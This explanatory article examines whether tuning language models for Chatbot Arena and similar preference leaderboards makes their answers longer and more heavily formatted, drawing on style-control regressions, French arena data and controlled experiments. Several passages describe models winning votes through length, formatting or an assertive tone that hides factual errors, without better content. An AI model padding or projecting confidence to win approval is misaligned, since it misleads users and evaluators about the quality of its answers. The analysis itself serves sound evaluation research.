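# Does Optimising Language Models for Chatbot Arena and Similar Leaderboards Make Their Answers Longer and More Heavily Formatted?

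## What is the claim, and how does a preference leaderboard work?

A preference leaderboard ranks language models by comparing their answers in pairs. A person, or sometimes another language model, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A statistical model then turns many thousands of these choices into one score per system. The best-known preference leaderboard is Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Critics say its voters favour answers that look impressive, meaning long ones with headers, bold text, bullet points and emoji. They argue that developers who tune a model for the ranking make it write this way for everyone, including people who want a short reply.

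Suppose somebody asks whether cooked rice can go in the freezer. One model answers in two sentences that it can, if it is frozen soon after cooking and reheated until it steams. Another gives a header with a snowflake emoji, a bold "Yes", five numbered steps for cooling and packing, a section of tips and a recipe for fried rice. The core advice is the same. If voters pick the longer answer because it looks thorough, the ranking measures something other than what its readers suppose. But a cook may find one of the tips, freezing the rice flat so that it thaws evenly, worth the extra reading, and the vote alone doesn't show which reason applied.

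### From prompt to rating

A comparison on Chatbot Arena is called a battle. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe how it works in *Chatbot Arena*, their paper on the platform. A visitor types any prompt, and the site sends it to two unnamed models and shows their answers side by side. The visitor votes for one of them, presses "tie" or "both are bad", or keeps chatting until a winner emerges. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It does not count votes that people cast once they know which model is which, and the researchers also used keywords to filter out conversations that mention a model or its maker.

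The designers sensibly asked voters to compare pairs of answers rather than give marks out of ten, because they could not expect thousands of strangers to apply the same grading rubric. As a result, voters follow no rubric and give no reasons, and they don't have to check facts or run code. In the data up to January 2024, the average conversation lasted 1.3 turns, so most votes followed a single exchange.

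Voters usually pick a winner. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135,634 votes from April to July 2025 and found that 27.5% were ties of either sort. More than a thousand of the prompts were bare greetings such as "hi there", where the two replies often hardly differed, yet voters still picked a winner in 79% of those battles. The paper suggests that such choices are arbitrary and add noise. Purely random votes would do limited harm, since they pull every win rate towards one half without favouring any model. A small but consistent lean towards the friendlier or better-decorated greeting would add up over many votes and favour the models that write that way.

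The votes then go into a Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking competitors from paired contests. It gives each language model a single number for its strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

and the fitting procedure looks for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. This is an ordinary logistic regression whose only inputs are the identities of the two contestants. The prompt does not enter into it, and neither does anything about the answers, so whatever moved the voter to click counts as strength of the model. (Style control, a later extension, adds length and formatting to the regression.)

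The published ratings use a scale borrowed from chess. In the launch post, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the win probability follows a logistic curve with base 10, and Arena, as the organisation now calls itself, explains in a technical note that it multiplies the strengths by 400 and adds 1,000. With ratings in place of raw strengths the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

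For a 100-point gap in A's favour, the exponent is −0.25. Ten to that power is about 0.56, so A's win rate is 1/1.56, or 64%. A 200-point gap gives 76%, and a 10-point gap gives a little over 51%. The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so the 1,000 cancels out.

Even a weak preference for style can change a ranking when models have similar ratings. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena: New models & Elo system update* (2023) rated GPT-4-Turbo at 1217 and Claude 2.1 at 1118, which is almost exactly the gap in the example. Below them, seven of the sixteen models in the table were within 25 points of each other. If a habit of presentation raised a model's win rate against its equals from 50% to 53%, the formula would give it about 21 more points. That would have been enough to move Vicuna-33B from ninth place to fourth.

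The same post reports that Chatbot Arena changed how it calculates ratings. It had started with the Elo system, which adjusts two players' ratings after each game according to how far the result differed from the prediction. Elo gives recent games more weight, which suits chess players because their ability changes over time. Most language models stay fixed once released, and the organisers had a full record of the votes, so in December 2023 they switched to fitting ratings to all the battles at once, ignoring their order and counting each tie as half a win and half a loss. This made the ratings steadier and the error margins more accurate, but it did not address which qualities people were voting for.

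Other leaderboards, such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, replace the voter with an LLM judge, a language model that reads both answers and picks the better one. These leaderboards are cheaper and quicker to run, and developers can use them privately during training.

### Who runs Chatbot Arena, and why rank matters

LMSYS, the research collective that had built the open model Vicuna, published the first leaderboard in May 2023, with nine models, 4,700 votes and Vicuna in first place. The project moved to its own site, lmarena.ai, in September 2024, according to LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024). Its leaders then formed Arena Intelligence Inc., which traded as LMArena (McKay, *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*), and they shortened the name to Arena in late January 2026. The company earns its income by selling evaluations to businesses, including the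 laboratories whose models it ranks. HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reported that by October 2026 investors valued the company at $3.1 billion and its annualised revenue had passed $100 million.

Developers care about their leaderboard rank because other people act on it. TechCrunch's *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry* (2026) credits the ranking with influence over "funding, launches, and PR cycles". The top spot can change hands within days. In November 2024 a Google model took it on the 14th, OpenAI took it on the 20th and Google regained it on the 21st. It is less clear how much rank influences the people who choose a model. *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) notes that companies often consult leaderboards, but of the eight computer scientists interviewed for it, seven said they mainly followed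 recommendations from colleagues and peers, and five had barely heard of leaderboards. That sample is too small, and too tied to one university, to settle the question. The pressure on developers may come more from investors and the press than from users.

### How preferences train a model

Developers also use pairwise preferences to train models, in much the same form as the leaderboard collects them. Once a model can follow instructions, its developer gathers pairs of answers in which somebody has marked the better one. In the older method these pairs first train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score. The usual recipe is Bradley–Terry over again, except that each answer now has a strength of its own:

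P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(score 2 − score 1))

The language model then writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty normally limits how far the language model moves from its starting version. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, uses no separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on the marked pairs, raising the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with a frozen copy of the starting model.

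Neither method has access to the reasons behind a choice. If the preferred answers in the data tend to be longer than the rejected ones, length helps predict which answer wins, and a model can learn this pattern even if no annotator cared about length.

Critics here invoke Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once somebody uses them for control. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) gives the popular version: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law can apply even to a measure that was good at the outset. Among answers that nobody has tuned, a long and well-organised one may well have more substance, so a voter who leans towards it will often be right. Once developers train for the vote, that preference becomes a mistake, because a model can easily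 add headers and extra paragraphs without adding substance.

### Four links and three routes

The complaint about Chatbot Arena is really a chain of four statements, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Votes favour style: longer and more heavily formatted answers win more often.
2. This favour exceeds what style adds to the answer, for instance by making it easier to read or by leaving room for more content.
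3. Developers optimise their models for the ranking.
4. Their models' answers become longer and more formatted as a result.

Any link in this chain could be false, and what remains of the complaint depends on which one is. If voters like long answers only because they contain more of what they need, a developer who optimises for the ranking makes its model better as well as wordier, and any remaining objection is mostly a matter of taste. If voters are biased towards long answers but developers treat the leaderboard as publicity and train on other things, the ranking misleads its readers but doesn't make the models worse. People in this debate also use evidence for one claim to support another. For example, a chart showing that high-ranked models write long answers is often offered as proof that the ranking made them do so, but the chart would look the same if capable models simply wrote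 more.

"Optimising for the ranking" needs some unpacking too, because a model can come to suit the arena's voters by three quite different routes.

The most direct way to optimise for the arena is to train on its data. Singh and colleagues point out that a company serving its own model can keep every prompt the model receives in battles, while a developer whose model runs on someone else's servers may have to ask for a 20% share of the data. They estimate that OpenAI and Google have each received around a fifth of all the arena's data. Arena also releases public datasets that include votes, and it tells visitors in *How It Works* that it passes some of their feedback to developers. Which part a developer trains on matters a good deal for style, because votes reflect voters' tastes while prompts alone mostly show what people ask about. Jung and colleagues found that about 30% of prompts concern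 programming and software, so a model could climb the ranking by practising on those without adding any bullet points to its answers.

A developer can also raise its rating without changing how it trains, by entering several unreleased variants under codenames and publishing the one that scores best. Singh and colleagues, several of whom work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, explain why this works even if the variants are equally good. Every measured rating contains some luck, so the highest of several ratings will, on average, be higher than a single rating. They tested this by entering two identical copies of a small model, Aya Vision 8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. The error margins were around 20 points either way, so a 17-point gap is about what chance would produce.

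Selection of this sort inflates a score without changing any answers, and it affects style only if the variants differ in style. The same researchers entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059. If one had been chattier, a developer going by the ranking alone would have released whichever version voters preferred, without anyone deciding to aim for chattiness. Arena's *FAQ* presents such testing, done under codenames, as a benefit to visitors, who get to try unreleased models early and whose votes can influence which ones move forward. Only variants that are later released publicly appear on the leaderboard.

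In the remaining route, developers train on preferences from paid annotators, their own users and LLM judges, and these sources may share the tastes of the arena's voters. A model trained this way would write long, formatted answers and do well on Chatbot Arena even if nobody at the company had looked at the ranking. This possibility is the hardest for critics to rule out, since the finished model looks the same either way. Telling the cases apart requires evidence of what the developer intended or how it built the model, such as the arena's statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, that the version of Llama 4 Maverick Meta entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

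In a funding announcement, LMArena (2026), the company that runs the leaderboard, named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the firms that use its evaluations to improve their models. It was advertising a product, and "evaluations" may well mean the private reports it sells rather than the public ranking. Still, the claim is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers look at the arena only for publicity.

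## How much do length and formatting help an answer win a vote?

Longer answers win more often on Chatbot Arena. The organisers estimate that a clear advantage in length is worth about 40 rating points between otherwise equal models, and that headers, lists and bold text add little more. Counting wins by the longer answer could not give this estimate, because more capable models may also write longer answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, published by the organisers in August 2024, describes style control, a method for separating the effect of style from the strength of the models.

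### Adding style to the regression

The basic Bradley–Terry model predicts a vote from the strengths of the two models, a and b, and nothing else. Style control adds one more quantity, s, for the difference in how the two answers look:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a − s))

When A's answer has more of what voters like, s is positive and A's predicted chance goes up. LMSYS built s from four features: length in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For each feature, the regression multiplies the difference between the two answers, z, by a coefficient, g:

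s = g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄

The differences can be measured directly from the text of the answers, but the coefficients are unknown, so the fitting procedure estimates them together with the strengths. This works because the same model writes at different lengths from one battle to the next. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of the battles where A's answer is longer, and in 45% of those where it is shorter. A's strength is the same in both groups, so it can't explain the gap, and the regression attributes the gap to length. If each model's answers never varied in length, the votes would provide very little information for separating length from strength. The values of a and b after this adjustment become the style-controlled ratings, as opposed to the raw ratings from the basic model.

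LMSYS also had to decide how to measure a difference in length. Twenty extra tokens double a reply of 20 tokens, but hardly anyone would notice them in a reply of 500. It therefore divides the difference between the two answers by their sum:

(A − B) / (A + B)

where A and B are the token counts. For 40 tokens against 20 this gives 20/60, or 0.33. For 520 against 500 it gives 20/1,020, or 0.02, so the same 20 tokens count for 17 times as much in the first pair. Only the ratio of the lengths matters: 1,000 tokens against 500 also gives 0.33. The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval starts from the plain difference in tokens instead, and so treats both pairs alike.

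Finally, LMSYS divides each feature by its standard deviation, which measures how widely the feature varies across battles. One unit of z is then a fairly typical gap between two answers, in length or in headers, so the coefficients can be compared.

### The 2024 results

LMSYS fitted the regression three times, with different features included:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
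|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Suppose two equally strong models give answers with the same formatting, but A's answer is longer by one standard deviation. The strengths cancel out, so s is 0.249 and A's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−0.249)), or about 56%. The style coefficients use natural logarithms, as *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes explicit for the same regression, whereas ratings use base 10. Multiplying 0.249 by 400 and dividing by the natural logarithm of 10 converts it to 43 rating points. The same conversion formula appears in *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French arena.

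LMSYS did not publish the size of one standard deviation in length. If it was a third on the (A − B)/(A + B) scale, an answer twice as long as its rival would gain the 43 points. If it was a fifth, an answer one and a half times as long would gain them.

Formatting helps far less than length. An increase of one standard deviation in lists is worth about 5 points, and the same increase in lists, headers and bold text together is worth 13. With the same votes but no length in the regression, lists alone seem to be worth 19 points and the three features together 37. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the estimate for lists then includes some of the effect of length. Leaving out formatting barely changes the estimate for length, whose coefficient falls only from 0.267 to 0.249 when formatting is added. Measuring formatting without controlling for length therefore overstates its effect,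 in these data almost threefold for the three features together.

These are modest numbers, but they moved some models a long way:

| Model | Raw rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
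| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The first five models in the table had shared sixth place. With style controlled, they ranged from fourth to eighteenth, and the two that fell furthest were the small, cheap versions of their makers' flagship models. One of these, GPT-4o-mini, was part of the reason for the analysis. LMSYS opened its post by asking why that model did so well and why Claude ranked lower than people's experience of it suggested. At the top of the leaderboard, a version of ChatGPT stayed first and two experimental versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed joint second. On the arena's harder prompts, the changes were larger for some models. Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied with ChatGPT for first.

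Claude 3 Opus gained only two places when LMSYS controlled for length alone, but eight when it controlled for formatting alone, even though length has by far the largest coefficient. A model's adjustment also depends on how far its habits differ from those of its rivals, so a model that writes at ordinary length with very few lists will gain little from the length control and a lot from the formatting control. The eight places overstate how much plain text lowered Opus's rank, because the formatting-only regression attributes some of the effect of length to formatting, as the coefficients show. Ranks also exaggerate differences when scores are close, since a few points can carry a model past several others.

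LMSYS acknowledged the main weakness of its method, which is that the regression can't separate the effect of length from the effect of whatever came with it, because nobody assigned answers to be long or short. For example, working through a problem step by step makes an answer longer and also more likely to be right, so the length coefficient includes some of the effect of being right. The organisers said they hoped to run randomised trials. Anyone can check the calculation, because Arena has released its ranking code with a worked example of the style-controlled leaderboard.

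### Emoji and a cheerful tone

By early 2025 the organisers had noticed that newer models sounded more emotional than older ones. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji count and tone to the regression, with tone rated on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. A Gemini model labelled the tone, and was told to ignore the user's messages and judge only how the chatbot expressed itself.

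Length came out at 0.2381, worth about 41 points, so its effect had hardly changed in eight months. Headers (0.0290), lists (0.0201) and bold text (0.0135) were again minor. The emoji coefficient was −0.0039, which is less than one rating point and in the opposite direction from what critics would expect. For tone the coefficients were:

| Tone | With length and formatting | Without them |
|---|---|---|
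| Very positive | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |
| Positive | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Neutral | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Negative | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Very negative | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |

Voters preferred friendly answers to flat ones, though even the largest of these effects was much smaller than that of length. The emoji result is harder to interpret because both versions of the regression also included tone. A Gemini model asked to spot enthusiasm may well treat emoji as a sign of it, and the tone terms would then include any effect of emoji. It is therefore safer to conclude only that emoji add nothing for voters beyond the cheerfulness they convey.

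Chen and colleagues also published plain win rates by tone, which show much larger differences. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But these percentages aren't adjusted for which models wrote the answers or how long the answers were, and the small coefficients suggest that such factors explain much of the gap. Contrary to the general pattern, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to people who ask a chatbot to insult them and then vote for the one that does.

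Adjusting for tone as well as style lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, while Claude 3.7 rose. Meta had openly customised that version of Maverick for human preference.

These seem to be the latest style coefficients that the organisers have published for ordinary chat. Huang and colleagues still compared their own estimates with the 2024 values in October 2026. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that style worked differently for answers based on web search, so in August 2025 the company left that leaderboard unadjusted while it studied the difference. In May 2026, after it began turning some ordinary chats into battles, the company added two terms unrelated to style. One corrects for voters' preference for the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage for models from the same company as the model the user had been talking to. Today's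 leading models came out long after the 2024 and 2025 estimates, so the true figure for length could now be higher or lower.

### What the newer votes suggest

In an independent blog analysis, Liu (2026) tried to predict the winners of about 98,000 battles from a set of 140,000 that Arena had released. The prediction used eleven surface features, including word count, bold text, bullet points and a measure of flattery, but not the models' names or the content of the answers. Given a random win and a random loss, it ranked the win higher 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Word count was easily the best predictor. Bullet points slightly lowered an answer's chances, and flattery had no detectable effect.

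Unlike style control, this regression does not account for model strength, so wins by strong, wordy models over weak, terse ones inflate the coefficient for word count. Liu therefore looked separately at battles between models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other. In these battles, the regression's predictions were right 58.5% of the time, and the coefficient for word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14. Paragraph structure and bullet points became more important.

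Liu overstates the role of formatting in concluding that it decides the winner when two models are evenly matched, since a prediction only 8.5 points better than guessing leaves most results unexplained. The fall in the word-count coefficient is more informative, because it shows how much of length's apparent advantage in a simple analysis comes from stronger models writing more. Even so, the lower coefficient, 0.14, may understate the effect of length. If voters like length, a wordy model that wins only as often as a terse one must be weaker in some other way, and that weakness will make its longer answers win less often.

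### A different crowd, with the same preference

Chatbot Arena's visitors might be unusual. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) offers a check, because Scale, a data company with a rival leaderboard, collects votes differently. Its users chat with a model of their choice, and the application occasionally asks them to compare that model's next answer with one from an unnamed second model. Most prompts are everyday questions and small talk. Coding makes up 12.4%, whereas Jung and colleagues classed about 30% of Chatbot Arena prompts as programming and software.

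These users liked long answers too. The first answer won only 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the second, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. If the order of the answers doesn't matter, the longer answer won more than three times as often as the shorter one, and the remaining comparisons were ties. But a gap of 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) is very large, and the percentages aren't adjusted for the strength of the models.

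Scale then fitted its own version of style control, with terms for length, formatting and loading time. Voters favoured answers that were longer, more heavily formatted and slower to load. Scale suggests that people take a delay as a sign of careful thought, though it accepts that an unmeasured factor could be responsible. Controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. The Gemini models wrote the longest answers of any tested. GPT-5 Chat and Claude Opus 4.1 rose from joint second to joint first. Scale published ranks and score changes but no style coefficients, so its estimate for length cannot be compared with the 43 points from Chatbot Arena.

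According to the report, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also tended to rank low. They often returned plain text, which Scale left as it was, while other models' answers appeared in the chat window with headings and lists. Controlling for formatting lifted o3 from ninth place to fifth, and o4-mini gained points without changing rank. With all three controls, o3 was ninth again, partly because it was slow and the control for loading time counted against it. The missing formatting probably had little to do with the quality of the models' reasoning. The case also suggests that a developer can lose votes by leaving formatting out, which is a separate effect from gaining votes by adding a lot of it.

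### Where the preference fades

In at least one arena, the longer answer had almost no advantage. *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models at role-play in awkward social situations, such as two old colleagues meeting after one has become far more successful. The longer answer won only 51.05% of comparisons. Winning answers were longer by a mean of 14 tokens and a median of 3.

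This arena differs from Chatbot Arena in several ways. Its models were instructed to reply in one to three sentences, with no rich formatting. At least three trained annotators judged each pair by detailed criteria. They had to give reasons for every preference, citing specific points from the text and avoiding vague comments such as "more thorough". Wang and colleagues believe that all of this helped, which is plausible, but they changed everything at once and so can't show which part mattered. Replies of a few sentences leave little room for padding, regardless of annotators' tastes. Extra length is also less useful in a line of dialogue than in an explanation of how to freeze rice. The result shows that people can judge answers without favouring the longer one, but not that asking Chatbot Arena's voters for reasons would have the same effect when answers run to several hundred words.

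The coefficients also average over many voters, some of whom may have quite different tastes. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) used an early set of Chatbot Arena votes to rank the models separately for each of the 115 people, out of 13,383, who had voted at least 25 times. They then compared each person's ranking with the ranking from everybody's votes, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.04 with Bradley–Terry ratings and 0.43 with Elo ratings.

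This is weaker evidence that a single leaderboard misleads most of its users than Gârbacea and colleagues take it to be, because the study collected too few votes from each person. The average person entered 59 prompts and there were 20 models, so each model appeared in only about six of that person's battles. A model that happens to win all six gets an extreme Bradley–Terry score. Elo starts every model at the same score and adjusts it in small steps, so chance results distort it less, which could explain why its correlations are higher. The paper's significance tests compare the average correlation with zero. It would be more informative to compare it with the correlation that people of identical taste would show after so few votes, which might also be low.

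Even so, some of the variation is probably real. Gârbacea and colleagues predicted each person's ranking from the topics and style of their prompts, with errors 35% smaller for Elo and 12% smaller for Bradley–Terry than when they used the average ranking alone, although they tested this on only 18 people. They did not measure how much each person liked long answers, so the 56% win rate from 2024 could mean that nearly every voter leans slightly towards length. It could also mean that half of the voters chose the longer answer 62% of the time and the other half didn't care. In the second case, a developer who lengthened every answer would gain the same number of points as in the first but please only half of the voters.

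## Do voters reward style itself, or the better content that comes with it?

Voters seem to reward both style and content, and votes alone cannot show how much each contributes. Critics of Chatbot Arena argue that presentation sways voters whatever the content, because readers take headers and bold text as a sign of care. Defenders reply that good answers tend to be fuller and better organised, so a voter who picks the longer answer is usually picking the better one. In the frozen rice example, critics would say the snowflake and numbered steps won the vote, while defenders would credit the tip about freezing the rice flat.

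A developer who adds markup or padding without improving an answer will win more votes if voters reward presentation itself, but will gain none if they respond only to content.

### Why regressions on votes cannot separate them

Style control measures how two answers look, but not how much useful content each one holds. Suppose voters care about both. Write z for the difference in style between two answers, q for the difference in useful content, and g and h for the weights that voters give to each:

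P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a − gz − hq))

Suppose also that, among answers by the same model, each extra unit of style comes with k extra units of content on average. A regression that includes z but leaves out q will then give style a coefficient of roughly

g + hk

Here g is the effect of style itself on votes, and hk is the effect of the content that tends to accompany it. LMSYS's 2024 estimate for length, 0.249, would fit voters who care only about length (g = 0.249, h = 0). It would fit equally well voters who ignore length (g = 0), if each unit of length brought half a unit of content (k = 0.5) and content had a weight of 0.498. More votes would make the estimate of the sum more precise, but they wouldn't show how much of it comes from g and how much from hk. The sum can also understate the effect of style. If a model rambles when it doesn't know the answer, k is negative, and the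 poor content of its long replies offsets some of the votes gained from their length.

The regression accounts for which model wrote each answer, but this adjusts only for the model's average quality, and a model may well write more on the questions it answers best. Each model's formatting is also fairly consistent. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) replaced the words in models' answers with a placeholder and kept only the markdown, the code for headers, bold text and lists. A classifier could still tell which chat model had written an answer more than 70% of the time. The regression therefore depends on answers that differ from a model's usual style, and there is probably a reason they differ, such as a question that needs more explanation.

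Comparing only answers of equal length has the same problem. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three people rated the emoji that eight models produced for a set of sentences, and models that produced more emoji scored higher, with a correlation of 0.90. When the comparison covered only pairs with the same number of emoji, Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from sixth place to first. But this comparison leaves out every pair in which one model did better by adding a fitting emoji. The three raters also barely agreed on how to rank the models, so the new order is no more reliable than the old one.

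### What 137,000 French votes show

The French government runs its own arena, Compar:IA, which opened in October 2024 and works much like Chatbot Arena. *What Wins a Vote?*, by Simonas Zilinskas of Compar:IA and two researchers at Université Paris Dauphine, analyses 137,293 French-language votes and ranks 116 models. It leaves out ties and measures only the text on the screen when the user voted. Besides length and formatting, it covers readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary. It measures variety as the share of different words within a moving window of 50 words, which hardly depends on the length of the answer.

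The table shows how much the odds of winning change when a feature increases by one standard deviation. All the estimates control for model strength.

| Feature | By itself | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
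| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

A 19% rise in the odds raises the chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 54.3%, and an 11% rise raises it to 52.6%. The estimate for bold shrinks from column to column because bold text tends to occur in long answers with headers and lists. The same overlap inflated LMSYS's formatting estimates when LMSYS did not control for length. The estimate for lists in the last column is too small to distinguish from zero.

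Bold ranks above length in the French study, whereas length ranked far above all formatting in LMSYS's results. The two studies measure length differently, so their figures are not comparable. Unlike LMSYS, the French study uses the plain difference in tokens, which treats 500 extra tokens the same whether the rival answer has 100 tokens or 2,000. That choice probably matters a good deal, because a standard deviation of extra length raised the odds by 44.6% among answers shorter than the median, compared with 6.3% among longer ones. The low overall figure for length may therefore be due more to how the study measured it than to any difference between French voters and others.

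The study also found that bold text had a smaller effect in longer conversations, which bears on the dispute between critics and defenders. Bold text raised the odds of winning by 30.1% in battles with a single exchange, but by only 7.4% where the user had continued the conversation. (These estimates cap extreme differences, so they don't average to the 19.0% in the table.) When the analysis also included length and language, the figures were 15.8% and 3.1%. The effect of vocabulary variety fell only from 16.2% to 13.7% in longer conversations, and the effect of length fell from 10.9% to 7.7%, but chance could explain both changes.

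Critics can argue that voters rely on appearance less once they have seen more of a model's work. However, users decide whether to continue, and those who do may differ from those who vote at once. Bold text may also have a smaller effect in long conversations partly because the study adds up bold passages over the whole conversation, so a given difference is spread over more text and stands out less. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the study adds up length in the same way and the effect of length fell much less.

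Those who think voters reward content can point to differences between types of task, which would not appear if voters simply liked decoration. Code blocks raised an answer's odds of winning by 13.1% when the user asked for code and lowered them by 6.1% when the user asked for a piece of writing. Bold text helped in eight of nine types of task, all but translation, where emphasis has little use. The researchers treat these results as exploratory, since they sorted prompts by keyword and did not check how accurate the sorting was. The figure for vocabulary variety also suggests that voters read the answers, because variety isn't visible at a glance, although the measure may partly reflect technical terms and other specific content.

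On Compar:IA, bold text raised the odds of winning by 20.3% among the lowest-rated models and by 13.5% among the highest-rated. This gives no support to a common explanation for the bias, which is that people fall back on style because they can no longer tell which of two strong models gave the better answer. Goedecke argues this in *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?*. He asked the arena about Lord Cornwallis's policies in British India and received two long answers that broadly agreed but had different emphases, and he couldn't say which was better. If this difficulty were the main cause, formatting should matter most in battles between the strongest models. The comparison is imperfect, because the ratings that define the two groups come from the same votes.

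The study also tested whether adjusted ratings agree better with benchmarks that don't depend on votes, as one would expect if style control removed a pure bias. Controlling for formatting slightly lowered the agreement on all seven benchmarks. The rank correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, fell from 0.717 to 0.703 across 38 models, and the correlation with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 0.753 to 0.741 across 32 models. Controlling for length and language as well lowered the two correlations to 0.635 and 0.664, respectively.

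None of these changes is statistically distinguishable from zero, and seven falls in a row are weaker evidence than they might seem, because the same models appear in several comparisons. Most of the benchmarks test science, mathematics or coding, and a model can be good at those without being good at explaining things. The result doesn't give critics the support they might have expected, but it doesn't show that the raw ratings are more accurate either.

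The comparison with the Epoch index also leaves out some of the models whose ranks changed most under style control. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, style control raised GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and lowered Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th. Many people would find the adjusted order easier to believe, but *What Wins a Vote?* points out that they would be judging it by what they already thought of the models.

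### Experiments that change the answers

Researchers can get further by altering answers themselves and recording how people react. In an experiment first released in 2023, Wu and Aji (2025), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve ways. Six versions had about 100 words and six had about 50, and within each group the answers were either correct or contained a particular kind of mistake. Pairing every version with every other, in both orders, gave 5,280 comparisons. The researchers recruited 377 crowd workers to judge them and 20 people with master's degrees, whom they call experts, to judge a sample of 200. They then turned the verdicts into Elo ratings, as Chatbot Arena did at the time:

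| Answer | Crowd, 100 words | Crowd, 50 words | Experts, 100 words | Experts, 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1002 | 1137 | 964 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 952 | 1024 | 873 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 941 | 1138 | 986 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 921 | 1108 | 855 |

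Crowd workers rated long answers with several major errors 55 points above short answers with none, which corresponds to winning 58% of the time. The errors were obvious. A sample answer about stress recommends ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Among crowd workers, halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating by 121 points, while filling it with major errors lowered it by only 66. Experts penalised the errors more heavily, taking off 270 points for them and 133 for the shorter length.

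Wu and Aji's crowd workers may have been less attentive than people who visit an arena with a question of their own. They were paid to judge answers to other people's questions, and their verdicts agreed with the experts' only slightly more often than chance. The experiment also doesn't isolate style, because an answer of 50 words usually contains less than one of 100. A reader may reasonably find a fuller answer more useful, but the extra content doesn't make it more accurate. Yet when Wu and Aji had judges rate accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, crowd workers put long correct answers 93 points above short correct ones for accuracy, although neither version contained a factual error.

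A confident tone can mislead in much the same way. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave five language models hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. They collected 7,200 judgements of 1,500 answers, with separate groups of crowd workers rating overall quality, marking errors and rating assertiveness. The instructions for those marking errors told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then examined a sample of 300 answers themselves for each type of error. Leaving out refusals, the shares of answers marked as containing a factual error were:

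| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. Assertive answers also received higher marks for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68, though this doesn't show which caused which. The researchers knew what they were testing when they counted the errors, and they concede that their counts are not strictly unbiased. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. That could explain why the researchers found fewer errors in them, but not why the crowd workers found more.

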